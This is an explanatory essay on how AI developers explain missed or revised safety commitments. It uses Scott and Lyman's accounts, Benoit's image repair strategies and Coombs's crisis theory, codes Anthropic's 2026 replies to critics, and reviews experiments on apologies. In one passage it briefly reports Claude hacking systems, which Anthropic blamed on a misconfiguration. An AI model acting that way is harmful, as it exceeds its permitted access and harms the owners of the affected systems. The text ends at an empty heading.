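# How AI developers explain broken safety commitments, and which explanations people believe

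## What an account is, and the ways organisations defend themselves

Companies that develop advanced AI models have made public promises about safety, for example about which tests they will run before releasing a model and what they will publish about the results. Many of these promises are voluntary, with no legal penalty for breaking them. When a company misses, delays or rewrites one, it usually faces criticism and replies with an explanation.

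In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised to publish a safety report with each new model, describing its tests for dangerous capabilities and their results, but releases a model without one. When journalists ask why, the developer might say that an outside tester ran late, that the model is a small update and needs no report, or that the promise never covered this product. It might also apologise and publish the report the following week, or not reply at all. Sociologists began sorting replies like these in the 1960s, communication scholars later drew up lists for companies, and experimenters have since tested which replies audiences accept.

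### Excuses and justifications

*Accounts*, by the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman (1968), defines an account as a statement made to explain unanticipated or improper behaviour, whether the speaker's own or another person's. People ask for an account when conduct falls short of what they expected, not when it is routine, so a developer that had never promised a report might not be asked to explain the lack of one.

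Scott and Lyman divided accounts into two kinds. An excuse grants that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. A justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, all things considered. In their example, a soldier who has killed in combat offers an excuse if he says that killing is wrong but he was following orders, and a justification if he says that the dead were enemies and deserved it. For the missing report, "our outside testers finished late" is an excuse and "this is only a minor update" is a justification. A developer that calls the update minor does not concede that a report was due, as it would by blaming late testers, so listeners can reasonably expect the next minor update to arrive without a report too.

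Scott and Lyman listed four common forms of excuse: accident, lack of knowledge or free will (which they called defeasibility, a legal term), biological drives, and scapegoating. They argued that people accept an accident as an excuse because accidents are rare for any one person, so someone who blames the traffic for every late arrival loses credibility. The same reasoning should apply to a developer whose second and third reports are also late, although Scott and Lyman were writing about everyday talk between people and ran no experiment.

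An account need not come from the accused. Scott and Lyman remarked that talk can throw bridges "between the promised and the performed", and *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) argues that the two sides often produce the account together. In one of its examples, a game warden catches a hunter with an untagged deer and tells him, in a friendly way, that he has to remember to tag it first thing. This offers the hunter forgetfulness as an excuse, and he accepts it, though he still gets a citation. Users or commentators can do something similar for a company when they suggest a reason for its conduct before it has given one.

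### Benoit's two-part accusation

William Benoit, a communication scholar, extended this work to organisations under the name of image repair theory. *Image Repair Discourse and Crisis Communication* (Benoit, 1997) argued that any attack on a reputation has two parts, that the accused is responsible for an act and that the act is offensive. A company's image is threatened only if an audience it cares about believes both, and what that audience believes matters more than what happened. A company can also be responsible for things it ordered, permitted or failed to do, such as publishing a report.

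Companies use denial and evasion of responsibility to dispute the claim that they are to blame. They try to reduce offensiveness by disputing the claim that the act was bad, and Benoit grouped corrective action with this strategy. In an apology, which he called mortification, the company disputes neither claim and asks for forgiveness. His five strategies have fourteen variants in total.

| Strategy | Part of the accusation it addresses | Variant | Company example |
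|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Responsibility | Simple denial | Coca-Cola called "absolutely false" Pepsi's charge that it raised prices for some customers but not others. |
| | | Shifting the blame | Exxon blamed Alaskan officials and the Coast Guard for delays in cleaning up the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. |
| Evasion of responsibility | Responsibility | Provocation | A firm moves its plant to another state and blames a new law that cut its profits. |
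| | | Defeasibility | Exxon could have made more of poor ocean conditions during the clean-up. |
| | | Accident | Sears, accused of car-repair fraud, called its mistakes "inadvertent". |
| | | Good intentions | Sears said it would never intentionally violate its customers' trust. |
| Reducing offensiveness | Offensiveness | Bolstering | Exxon's chairman said the company had moved "swiftly and competently" after the spill. |
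| | | Minimisation | An Exxon official spoke of 300 dead birds when Alaska had retrieved tens of thousands. |
| | | Differentiation | Sears described the unneeded repairs as preventative maintenance. |
| | | Transcendence | A company that experiments on animals points to the benefits for humans. |
| | | Attacking the accuser | Pepsi answered criticism from Coca-Cola by accusing it of making other customers subsidise McDonald's. |
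| | | Compensation | A cinema that had turned away disabled people offered them free passes. |
| Corrective action | Offensiveness | (none) | AT&T, after a breakdown in its long-distance service, promised to spend billions on reliability. |
| Apology (mortification) | Neither | (none) | AT&T's chairman apologised to everyone the breakdown had affected. |

The examples of the plant and the animal experiments are Benoit's hypotheticals, and the ocean conditions are a defence he thought Exxon had underused. The other examples are things companies said or did.

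The scheme is less tidy than it looks in the table. Benoit counted the claim that an act harmed nobody as simple denial, although it is really a claim about offensiveness. Bolstering disputes neither part of the accusation, but tries to outweigh both with good things the organisation has done elsewhere. Authors also use the labels differently, so two studies of "excuses" may have tested quite different sentences. For Scott and Lyman, scapegoating means claiming to have reacted to someone else's behaviour, which Benoit would call provocation. Benoit uses "shifting the blame" for the claim that somebody else did it.

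Companies also combine strategies. AT&T first tried to shift the blame, then apologised and announced repairs in the same statement. A company can take corrective action without being guilty. The makers of Tylenol denied responsibility when a poisoner tampered with their capsules, but still introduced tamper-resistant packaging.

Benoit drew his advice about what works from cases like these. A case study can show what Exxon said, but it can't separate the effect of those statements from the effect of the spill itself. In *Crises and Crisis Management*, a review of the management and communication literature, Bundy, Pfarrer and colleagues (2017) note that critics fault the whole field for basing many of its prescriptions on cases and anecdotes. Timothy Coombs developed his theory to try to fix this.

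### Matching the response to the blame

Benoit's list covers what a company can say but not how to choose among the options. Coombs's situational crisis communication theory (SCCT) gives a rule for choosing, and its supporters have tested the theory mainly by experiment. SCCT draws on attribution theory in psychology, which holds that people look for the causes of sudden, bad events. The more they blame the organisation, the angrier they become and the worse they think of it.

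SCCT therefore arranges responses by how much responsibility they accept. Bundy and colleagues describe the range as running from defensive to accommodative, with denial at one end, apology and promises of correction at the other, and excuses and justifications in between. The theory asks an organisation to move along that range as the blame increases. The procedure, as the Institute for Public Relations' *Crisis Management and Communications* sets it out, goes like this:

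1. Work out which type of crisis the media and the public think they are looking at. The type predicts how much responsibility they will assign.
2. Check for two things that add to the blame: a history of similar crises, and a poor reputation beforehand.
3. Give everyone at risk a base response. It consists of instructions for staying safe, plus sympathy and any news of corrective steps.
4. Add further strategies according to the level of blame.

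| Type of crisis | Examples | Responsibility the public assigns | What to add to the base response | What to add if there is a history of crises or a poor reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, false rumour, workplace violence, product tampering | Minimal | Nothing | Excuse or justification |
| Accidental | Equipment failure; a challenge from people who say the organisation is behaving improperly | Low | Excuse or justification | Compensation or apology |
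| Preventable | Human error; misdeeds by management | Strong | Compensation or apology | Compensation or apology |

The table leaves out a few rules. Denial and attacks on the accuser suit only rumours and challenges. Reminders of past good works can accompany any response, and compensation is due whenever victims suffer serious harm. "Justification" has a narrower meaning here than in Scott and Lyman. It means playing down the damage, which Benoit calls minimisation. "Excuse" covers all four of Benoit's ways of evading responsibility.

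Under SCCT, an apology is the recommended response only in some cases. Apologies and compensation cost more than excuses, and when the public assigns little blame, they protect the organisation no better. An overly apologetic response can even make people suspect that the situation is worse than they had thought.

Coombs has since revised the scheme. His *Crisis Communication as Course Correction* drops rumours and challenges from the list of crisis types and adds three to the preventable group: data breaches, management misconduct (where managers knowingly do wrong) and the "scansis" (a crisis that is also a scandal). When blame is low or moderate, he now recommends the base response alone, with no excuse added. He also reports that apology and compensation bring no measurable benefit when a crisis provokes strong moral outrage, which people feel when they see injustice and greed as well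 as responsibility. In such a crisis, he considers the best remaining course to be acknowledging the moral violation and describing what the organisation is doing to behave better. He reads the evidence as showing that SCCT's recommended responses reduce reputational damage in every type of crisis except misconduct and scansis.

The missing safety report could be classified in four ways. If a publishing system failed, the crisis is accidental. If an employee forgot, it is human error and therefore preventable. If executives skipped the report to beat a rival to market, it is misconduct, and an apology may do nothing. Under the older list, an outside critic's complaint about the report could also count as a challenge, and the theory would then permit a flat denial. In all four cases, outsiders see only that the report is not on the company's website. The developer knows which case is true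 but its audience has to guess, so much depends on how people classify a broken promise before they hear any account of it.

SCCT is also an imperfect fit because it grew out of spills, recalls and accidents, which have identifiable victims. A missing report may have none, and then half of the base response, telling people how to protect themselves, is of little use. Coombs's definition of a crisis still covers a missing report, because it includes any perceived violation of expectations that matter to stakeholders, provided it can lead to bad outcomes for them or for the organisation.

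### What the studies measure

To say that a response "works" is to say little until one knows what the researchers measured. Four outcomes recur:

- **Reputation** is an overall judgement of how well an organisation meets people's expectations.
- **Trust** is a willingness to rely on it when it could let you down.
- **Legitimacy** is the judgement that its conduct is proper and that it is entitled to carry on.
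- **Buying intentions** are what respondents say they would purchase, which is not the same as what they go on to buy.

Some studies also record anger, share prices, or whether people plan to speak badly of the organisation to others.

These outcomes can change independently. SCCT research has mostly tested the link between blame and reputation. The Institute for Public Relations describes the links from reputation to buying intentions and negative word of mouth as confirmed so far but less developed. In experiments reviewed by Bundy and colleagues, accommodative responses repaired trust best after failures of competence, while defensive responses worked best after failures of integrity. One study in the review found that a response's success also depended on whether investors or the general public were judging it.

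A good reputation can protect an organisation or make the damage worse. Bundy and colleagues compare two findings. Carmakers with high reputations suffered more than others after product recalls, while companies with high reputations lost less on the stock market after disappointing earnings. They suspect that severity explains the difference, since the carmaker result held only for recalls involving serious hazards, but they call the evidence equivocal. A developer known for caution therefore can't rely on this evidence to assume that its reputation will protect it when it breaks a safety promise.

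An AI company's explanation could affect sales and trust very differently. A business customer may keep paying for a model because it writes code well, while a regulator who read the same explanation stops taking the company's word. An experiment that found no drop in buying intentions would therefore be weak evidence about whether the regulator still trusts the company.

### What AI developers have promised

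The promises take three main forms. One is the safety framework, a policy that sets out the tests and safeguards a developer requires for its advanced models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Because a company writes its own framework, it can also revise it, which is different from breaching the version in force.

The other two forms are commitments that companies made to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments cover adversarial testing, information sharing, security, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on society's greatest challenges. At the Seoul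 summit in May 2024 sixteen companies, some of which had also made the White House commitments, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These cover risk management, accountability and transparency, and centre on safety frameworks.

The White House text comes closest to the invented case because it says that public reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted". However, the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A company that released a less powerful model could reply that the promise did not cover it.

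In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on whether they had done what they said. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the text, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two team members independently scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

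The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, but had had much less time than the others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The commitment to label AI-generated content scored highest, at 92.2%, but half of the companies passed by default because they made no audio or image models. Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, scored worst. The paper gives that average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the companies with zero but the table of scores gives full marks.

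All sixteen companies publicly reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues put down to market incentives. Only five met the indicator for reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. At the end of 2024, then, most signatories had a gap similar to the missing report, although several were not mainly model developers.

A score of zero in this study means that the scorers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which is weaker than showing that the company broke it. For seven of the eight commitments, the companies never promised to publish proof, and there are good reasons to withhold some of the proof about security. The eighth commitment was to report publicly, so a missing report is much closer to a breach.

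A company can still dispute what a commitment requires. Meta said that it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave no information-sharing credit for this, because they took "sharing" to mean passing on information that is not already public. The White House text does not settle the dispute, and it rarely defines what would count as keeping a commitment. The two scorers disagreed largely because of this vagueness. Such loose wording lets almost any signatory use Benoit's simplest defence, that no breach occurred.

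## How AI developers' explanations fit the categories

A company's statement is harder to sort into these categories than the examples from Exxon and Sears suggest. A single reply often answers several charges, ignores others, and includes sentences that aren't part of any defense. If two readers each give the whole reply one label, they may well disagree, and they won't be able to see why from the labels. It helps to work in small steps and write each one down.

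### A coding procedure

1. Find the commitment. Copy the text in force on the day of the conduct, with its date and version. If there was no written commitment, record that.
2. State the charge in the critic's words. Separate what the company did from the critic's reason for calling it wrong.
3. Split the reply into claims. A claim is the smallest part that a listener could accept while rejecting the part beside it.
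4. Give each claim a strategy. Decide first whether it disputes the company's responsibility, disputes that the act was bad, or concedes both. Then pick the variant from Benoit's list. If two variants fit, record both, and if none fits, record that too.
5. List the charges that no claim answers.

A second person should then repeat the last three steps without seeing the first person's results.

The procedure records what a company claims; whether the claim is true needs a separate note. Benoit (2000), in *Another Visit to the Theory of Image Restoration Strategies*, similarly recommends judging first whether a defence is well made, then looking for outside evidence of its effect. In Exxon's case, evidence from outside the company contradicted its praise of its own clean-up. Benoit also points out that one defence can reach several audiences. He counts at least five for a company accused of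 dumping waste: environmentalists, shareholders, regulators, customers and local voters. An argument that satisfies one audience may fail with another, so a coder should also note whom each claim seems meant for.

### Amodei's reply to Calvin

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Safety advocates objected. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than under existing law. Anthropic defended the draft and offered some changes. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*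 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin two days later in a long post on X.

Calvin's criticism went well beyond the bill. He listed nine things Anthropic had done and asked what kind of company it was. Most of them involved Anthropic speeding up or loosening its own rules, though Amodei had recently called for the whole industry to slow down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), paraphrases Calvin as arguing that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's staff would have condemned them as proof that a rival was putting profit ahead of humanity.

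*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list and summarises Amodei's answer to each part. The table shows the results of applying the procedure to those answers.

| What Calvin criticised | Written commitment at stake | Amodei's answer | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals, Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending of computing power on AI research | None | This is ordinary business, and it predates his call to slow down | Differentiation, then simple denial of any inconsistency |
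| Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped commitments to slow or stop unilaterally | Earlier versions of the policy | The company needs flexibility | Transcendence or defeasibility |
| A second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on models used inside the company | The Responsible Scaling Policy, which it supplements | The company needs flexibility | Transcendence or defeasibility |
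| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a "misconfiguration", which Anthropic later walked back | None | Anthropic could have handled it better, but the right number of errors is not zero | Part of an apology, then minimisation |
| The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | None | The same | The same |
| The draft bill, which would override parts of state law | A stated position: override state law only for "a very strong federal standard" | The same | The same |

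The first step of the procedure shows that only two of Calvin's nine items involve a written safety commitment. One other involves a position that Anthropic says it has held since 2024. Calvin mainly accuses the company of acting against its own stated view of the danger, which is a real charge but different from breaking a promise.

The flexibility answer is hard to code because flexibility can serve different purposes. A company that says it could not foresee how the technology would develop is pleading defeasibility. One that says it needs room to stay ahead of rivals because its lead makes everyone safer is using transcendence. Anthropic had earlier described much of the compliance framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. That description plays down the difference between the two documents, and Calvin's complaint depends on that difference.

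The rest of Amodei's reply addresses the whole list. He thanks Calvin and says that large AI companies should face harsh criticism basically every day. This is the opposite of attacking the accuser, and Benoit has no category for it. He agrees that "some of the examples you cite were mistakes by Anthropic" but rejects the thrust of the post. He argues that a good fraction of what Calvin criticises follows from his "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic raises the industry's standard by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He says this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. This argument is transcendence, because it presents pursuing a lead as a means to a more important goal.

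He then lists nine things that he says made AI safer and cost Anthropic commercially:

- its role in California's AI safety law, SB 53
- strict safeguards against biological misuse
- a delay in releasing its Mythos-class models
- a policy essay
- a clash with the Pentagon
- support for export controls
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China
- detailed reports on its models
- a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which 凤凰网 says still needed shareholders' approval

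These, he writes, "far outweigh" Calvin's list. In Benoit's scheme this is bolstering.

The delay is the most concrete of the nine decisions. Constantin reports that Anthropic had the Mythos-class models in February and released them generally in June, once it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a large part of a several-month lead by waiting, but 凤凰网 notes that he gave no figure for the lost revenue or the harm avoided. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal through the nine decisions. He also thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled several of them, which would make those weaker evidence of what Anthropic would give up by choice.

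In his answers, Amodei never denies that Anthropic did what Calvin listed, and he rarely places the responsibility elsewhere. In Scott and Lyman's terms, his reply is mostly justification. He concedes that the company could have better handled things it said or circulated, namely the letter, the remark and the draft bill. He defends everything on the list that Anthropic builds, buys or has written into its own rules, including the item that most clearly concerns a dropped safety commitment. Someone who saw only the words "I take responsibility" in the headline could easily think he had admitted fault on that item.

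Even the admissions fall short of an apology in Benoit's sense. Saying something "could have been handled better" admits fault without expressing regret, and the remark about error rates then makes the fault look normal. One coder could reasonably classify the whole reply as an apology and another as a justification, which is the reason to code it claim by claim.

Two points remain unanswered at the last step. Anthropic made the computing deals before Amodei's call to slow down, which explains why it made them but not why it should continue with them afterwards. Mowshowitz's summary also includes no answer to the comparison with OpenAI. Calvin wanted to know whether Anthropic judges itself as it would judge a rival, but Amodei weighs the company's good decisions against its bad ones.

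### One criticism, several replies

Amodei's post was also the last of several differing responses to the leaked bill. In Anthropic's first response, a spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This statement fits the bolstering category and contains no concession.

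Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then posted a longer defence, reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He agreed that the draft "could be improved" and said Anthropic would rewrite the part on state law to match its original intentions. The promise is corrective action, and the mention of intentions is an excuse. He conceded less on the power to block a model, arguing that it was substantial and needed guarding against abuse. Stanciuc (2026) put the promised rewrite in the headline, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The next day, Amodei admitted that the company could have handled the bill better.

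Within a week of the leak, Anthropic praised the draft, then promised changes, then admitted some fault. A coder who looked at only one of these statements could assign a different category depending on which one they picked. Benoit faced the same difficulty with Coca-Cola and Pepsi, whose attacks and defences he traced through more than 40 advertisements over almost three years. Mowshowitz's objection to Cimino's post belongs to the last step of the procedure. He thought the post addressed particular marginal complaints but never acknowledged the central problem with the bill or with the decision to circulate it.

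### Other statements, and sentences that fit two categories

Anthropic has given other kinds of explanation for its safety policies. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* points to other documents for some legal duties. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, defends the new version against the complaint that it abandons hard commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, by a critic, summarises the company's own review of what the earlier versions had achieved. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is an archive of safety goals it has completed or changed. The last row of the table comes from a statement by Amodei about political bias, which is unrelated to a safety commitment but is a clear example of a denial. All eight rows come from one developer, so they show how the categories apply but not how often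 the industry uses each one.

| Statement | What it explains | Strategy | Also fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Congress, in Mowshowitz: "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals" | Hacking by Claude | Accident | Differentiation |
| Cimino, in Mowshowitz: the bill's risk threshold came from California law | A threshold that critics called too high | Minimisation | Shifting the blame |
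| Anthropic: where the law asks for more than the policy, or for something different, "separate documents" will cover it | The policy's limited scope | Simple denial (there is no gap) | Differentiation |
| *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise" the policy | A dropped commitment | Simple denial (there is no breach) | |
| *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: the old text warned that key commitments might go if other developers did not adhere to similar ones | A dropped commitment | Provocation | Transcendence |
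| Anthropic's review, in *A Matter of Trust*: the policy led to better safeguards and to imitators, but not to agreement about risk, and governments moved slowly | A rewritten policy | Defeasibility | Corrective action |
| Anthropic: "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict" | A goal it might miss | Defeasibility, in advance | |
| Amodei: the charge that its models are uniquely biased is "not only unfounded" but contradicted by data | Alleged political bias | Simple denial | |

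Some sentences fit two categories only because they contain two claims. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. "That is totally on us", he wrote, and critics should be saying that "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing". The first part admits a fault and the second dismisses a different charge, so each can be categorized separately. The letter to Congress can be split the same way. The word "misconfiguration" presents the hacking as an accident, and the denial of "misaligned goals" presents it as a less alarming kind of event. The accident claim is weaker than it looks, because a misconfiguration is usually somebody's mistake and SCCT treats human error as preventable.

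Other claims can be read in two ways, and the most important here is the argument from competition. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) criticises the leaders of AI companies for their "excuse" for building something they consider dangerous, which is that they can't stop the train but can race more safely than the competition. In Scott and Lyman's terms, only the first part is an excuse, because the leaders are claiming to have no choice, while the claim that they race more safely than others would is a justification.

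A coder can often tell an excuse from a justification by asking what the company would do if its rivals stopped. If the answer is that it would stop too, the company is offering an excuse, and critics can hold it to that answer when its rivals agree to stop. If it would carry on anyway, it is offering a justification. The policy's old warning about other developers is closer to an excuse, since it made the change depend on what they did. Amodei's "race to the top" is closer to a justification, because it gives a reason for wanting the lead.

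An explanation that blames an unauthorised change can also be coded in two ways. Suppose a chatbot starts giving dangerous answers and its developer says that an employee altered its instructions without permission. Coders will call this shifting the blame if they see the employee as a separate party, or defeasibility if they see the company and its staff as one actor. Either way, they should note that the developer hasn't answered the charge that it let a single person make such a change.

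### Breach, delay and revision

An explanation that answers one kind of failure may not answer another, so the coder has to establish which kind occurred. A breach is a failure to do what the commitment required at the time. In a delay, the company misses a date but still accepts the duty. A revision changes the text of the commitment. Suppose a developer promised to publish a safety report with every new model. It commits a breach if it never publishes one, and a delay if it publishes the report three weeks after the model. If it edits the promise a week before releasing a minor model so that only major models are covered, that is a revision, and the new text doesn't require a report for that model.

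To tell these apart, a coder needs dated versions of the text, which not every company keeps in public. Anthropic's archive, for example, reproduces a goal as the company set it on 19 February 2026. The goal was to be able, by 1 January 2027, to find ways round its own safeguards as effectively as all the outside participants in its reward programme could. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October, so it never needed the warning about unpredictable research. Had it missed the date, anyone could have checked whether it had changed the date or the wording beforehand.

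Delays fit the theory most easily of the three, because excuses such as late testers or hard research suit them and the company can repair the failure by finishing the work. But if a promise has no date, it can never be late, and a delay can turn into a breach without anyone being able to say when.

Revising a commitment fits the theory much less well, because a company that writes its own rule can change it before breaking it. Benoit divides an accusation into two parts, that the accused is responsible and that the act was wrong. The company is clearly responsible, since it wrote both versions, so the dispute is almost entirely about whether the revision was wrong. The company can point out that it broke no rule and, if the old text reserved a right to revise, that it warned everybody.

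This defence may be accurate and still fail to answer the charge. The post from inside Anthropic defending the policy change of February 2026 notes that the right to revise was always there. But it also grants that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally under some conditions, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". The company denies that it broke the policy but concedes that it let people believe the policy was firmer than it was. A coder should keep these two charges separate. The second is the serious one for anyone who had relied on that belief.

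Revisions also change the usual order of events. Scott and Lyman, Benoit and Coombs all describe a company that acts, faces criticism and then explains itself. A company that revises a policy can publish its reasons in the same announcement, before anyone criticises it. It can even present the revision as corrective action, by arguing that the old promise was unrealistic. The offence and the corrective action can then be the same act, which Benoit's scheme does not allow for. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by outside researchers, partly accepts the argument about unrealistic promises in Anthropic's case. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

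Revisions to safety commitments are also hard to classify under situational crisis communication theory (SCCT). A revision is deliberate, so it is not an accident, but it breaks no rule, so it is not clearly misconduct. Whether it counts as a crisis depends on whether people expected the original wording to stay in place.

Counting breaches is also a flawed way to compare companies, because a developer could improve its record by promising less. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into the Details*, writes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". If he is right, there is little in the policy to breach. A fair comparison would also count revisions and note whether each one strengthened or weakened the developer's commitments.

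### How far coders can be expected to agree

One published attempt to code AI companies' explanations is a master's thesis at the Louvain School of Management and Vytautas Magnus University. Myroniuk (2026), in *Crisis Communication of Big Tech Firms During AI-Related Ethical Scandals*, studied official statements from three episodes:

- Google's Project Maven (2017–2019)
- OpenAI's governance crisis and copyright controversy (2023–2024)
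- the dispute over bias in Amazon's facial recognition system, Rekognition (2018–2021)

She coded how the texts assigned responsibility, where the response fell on a range from deflecting blame to pre-empting it, what reforms they promised, which channels and speakers they used, and whether they showed signs of "ethics-washing", or moral language used to manage an image without real reform. This is broader than coding by strategy, and it mixes description with judgement, since finding a promise in a text is far easier than telling whether it is sincere.

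Myroniuk then surveyed 389 people across Europe in April and May 2026. Each rated a standardised version of the company's response in one of the three cases, assigned at random. OpenAI's response scored best on trustworthiness, accountability and sincerity, and Amazon's, which deflected blame, scored worst on all three. Yet OpenAI also drew the most suspicion of ethics-washing. Myroniuk concludes that the most credible responses combine corrective action with governance changes that outsiders can observe.

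The survey only weakly supports that conclusion. The three groups read about different companies, scandals and responses, so the ratings can't show which of these made the difference. To isolate the effect of the response, an experiment would have to keep the company and scandal the same and change only the wording. Also, none of the three cases is mainly about a broken safety commitment. The thesis is a small early attempt, useful mainly because it studies company texts and audience ratings together.

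For a rough idea of how well coders might agree, the best guide so far is the scoring of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues, whose two scorers gave the same answer 75.6% of the time. That sounds high, but each answer was a yes or a no, and two people guessing would often match. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

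If both scorers said yes in about 53.3% of cases, the rate in the final scores, they would have agreed by chance about 50% of the time. Kappa, which adjusts the observed agreement of 75.6% for chance, is then (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51. Content analysts usually hope for 0.7 or 0.8.

Coding explanations by strategy will probably go worse, at least at first, because coders must choose among fourteen variants and also agree on where each claim starts and ends. Merging the variants into broader groups may not help much, because in four of the eight Anthropic statements in the table above, one possible reading disputes responsibility and the other disputes offensiveness, which Benoit treats as separate. A shared rule for the argument from competition would probably help more, as would having coders practise on a few statements together before they work alone.

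## The case for admitting fault and correcting it

Benoit recommended apology most strongly of his five strategies. According to *Rethinking Crisis Response* (Yang and Chuenterawong, 2025), his reason was that accepting responsibility works best when the public finds the apology sincere. The fuller version of this advice is to apologize and also correct the problem.

Critics of a company that has broken a promise want somebody to accept responsibility. An admission meets that demand, whereas denials and excuses give critics a reason to keep pressing it. Critics also want to know whether the same thing will happen again. They can learn little about that from regret, because a company can regret every late report and still publish the next one late. They have more reason to expect better if the company offers a fix they believe in.

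A rough formula shows how much depends on that belief. Let r be the chance of a repeat that listeners expected before they heard about the fix, e the share of repeats that the fix would prevent, and c their confidence that the company will carry it out. They should now expect a repeat with probability

r × (1 − c × e)

Suppose a developer has skipped a safety report, and its users think it is 50% likely to skip the next one. It promises to hold back every future model until the report is online, which would prevent 80% of such lapses if kept. Users who are 90% confident in the promise should now put the chance of a repeat at 14%. Those who are 10% confident should put it at 46%, only slightly lower than before. Admitting fault also helps make the promise believable, since a company that denies having a problem has no obvious reason to fix it. Users usually have to judge how likely the company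 is to keep its promise before they can find out whether it does.

### Experiments on apologies

Bagley, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *No Excuses*, compared all of Benoit's image repair strategies by randomly assigning 534 people to 14 groups, one for each strategy, and surveying their reactions. A factor analysis of the answers gave five scales: learning, appropriateness, character, rectification and sincerity. In nearly all instances, apology and corrective action led to significantly stronger "perceptions of apology". Attempts to justify, minimise or deflect blame came across as weaker.

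That outcome measure inherently favours the two winning strategies. People rating a statement as an apology will mark down an excuse, which wasn't meant as one, and any promise to fix the problem will score well on a rectification scale. An excuse could persuade readers that the company was less to blame and still score badly. The groups also averaged only about 38 people, and each group judged a single strategy, while real companies combine several. So the experiment is good evidence that people can recognise an apology, but much weaker evidence that they would trust the company that made it.

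In an earlier paper, *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) tested six components of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, repentance, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness. In the two experiments, described in Ohio State University's *The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), participants imagined hiring for an accounting department they managed. In a previous job, the candidate had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains, and he apologised when confronted. Half of the participants learned that he hadn't known the tax rules, and the other half that he had done it knowingly.

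In the first experiment, 333 adults recruited online were told only which components an apology contained. In the second, 422 students read an actual apology. Both groups rated the apologies from 1 to 5 on how effective, credible and adequate they were. Apologies with more components scored higher. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most, followed by offering repair, and asking for forgiveness mattered least. The components mattered in the same order whether the fault came from ignorance or dishonesty, but participants were less willing to accept an apology for dishonesty.

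This fits the view, because the two most valuable components are the ones its supporters recommend. But Lewicki and colleagues also had people rate the apology, and a manager might rate an apology highly and still hire someone else. The apology also came from one person, who can feel regret in a way that a company can't.

Another reason to discount ratings from imagined scenarios is that someone who reads about a hypothetical wrong may overrate an apology that would disappoint the person wronged. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements*, De Cremer and colleagues found that people react less positively to an apology than they expect to, and called apologies "only the first step of the reconciliation process".

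### Cases, and the California cattle industry

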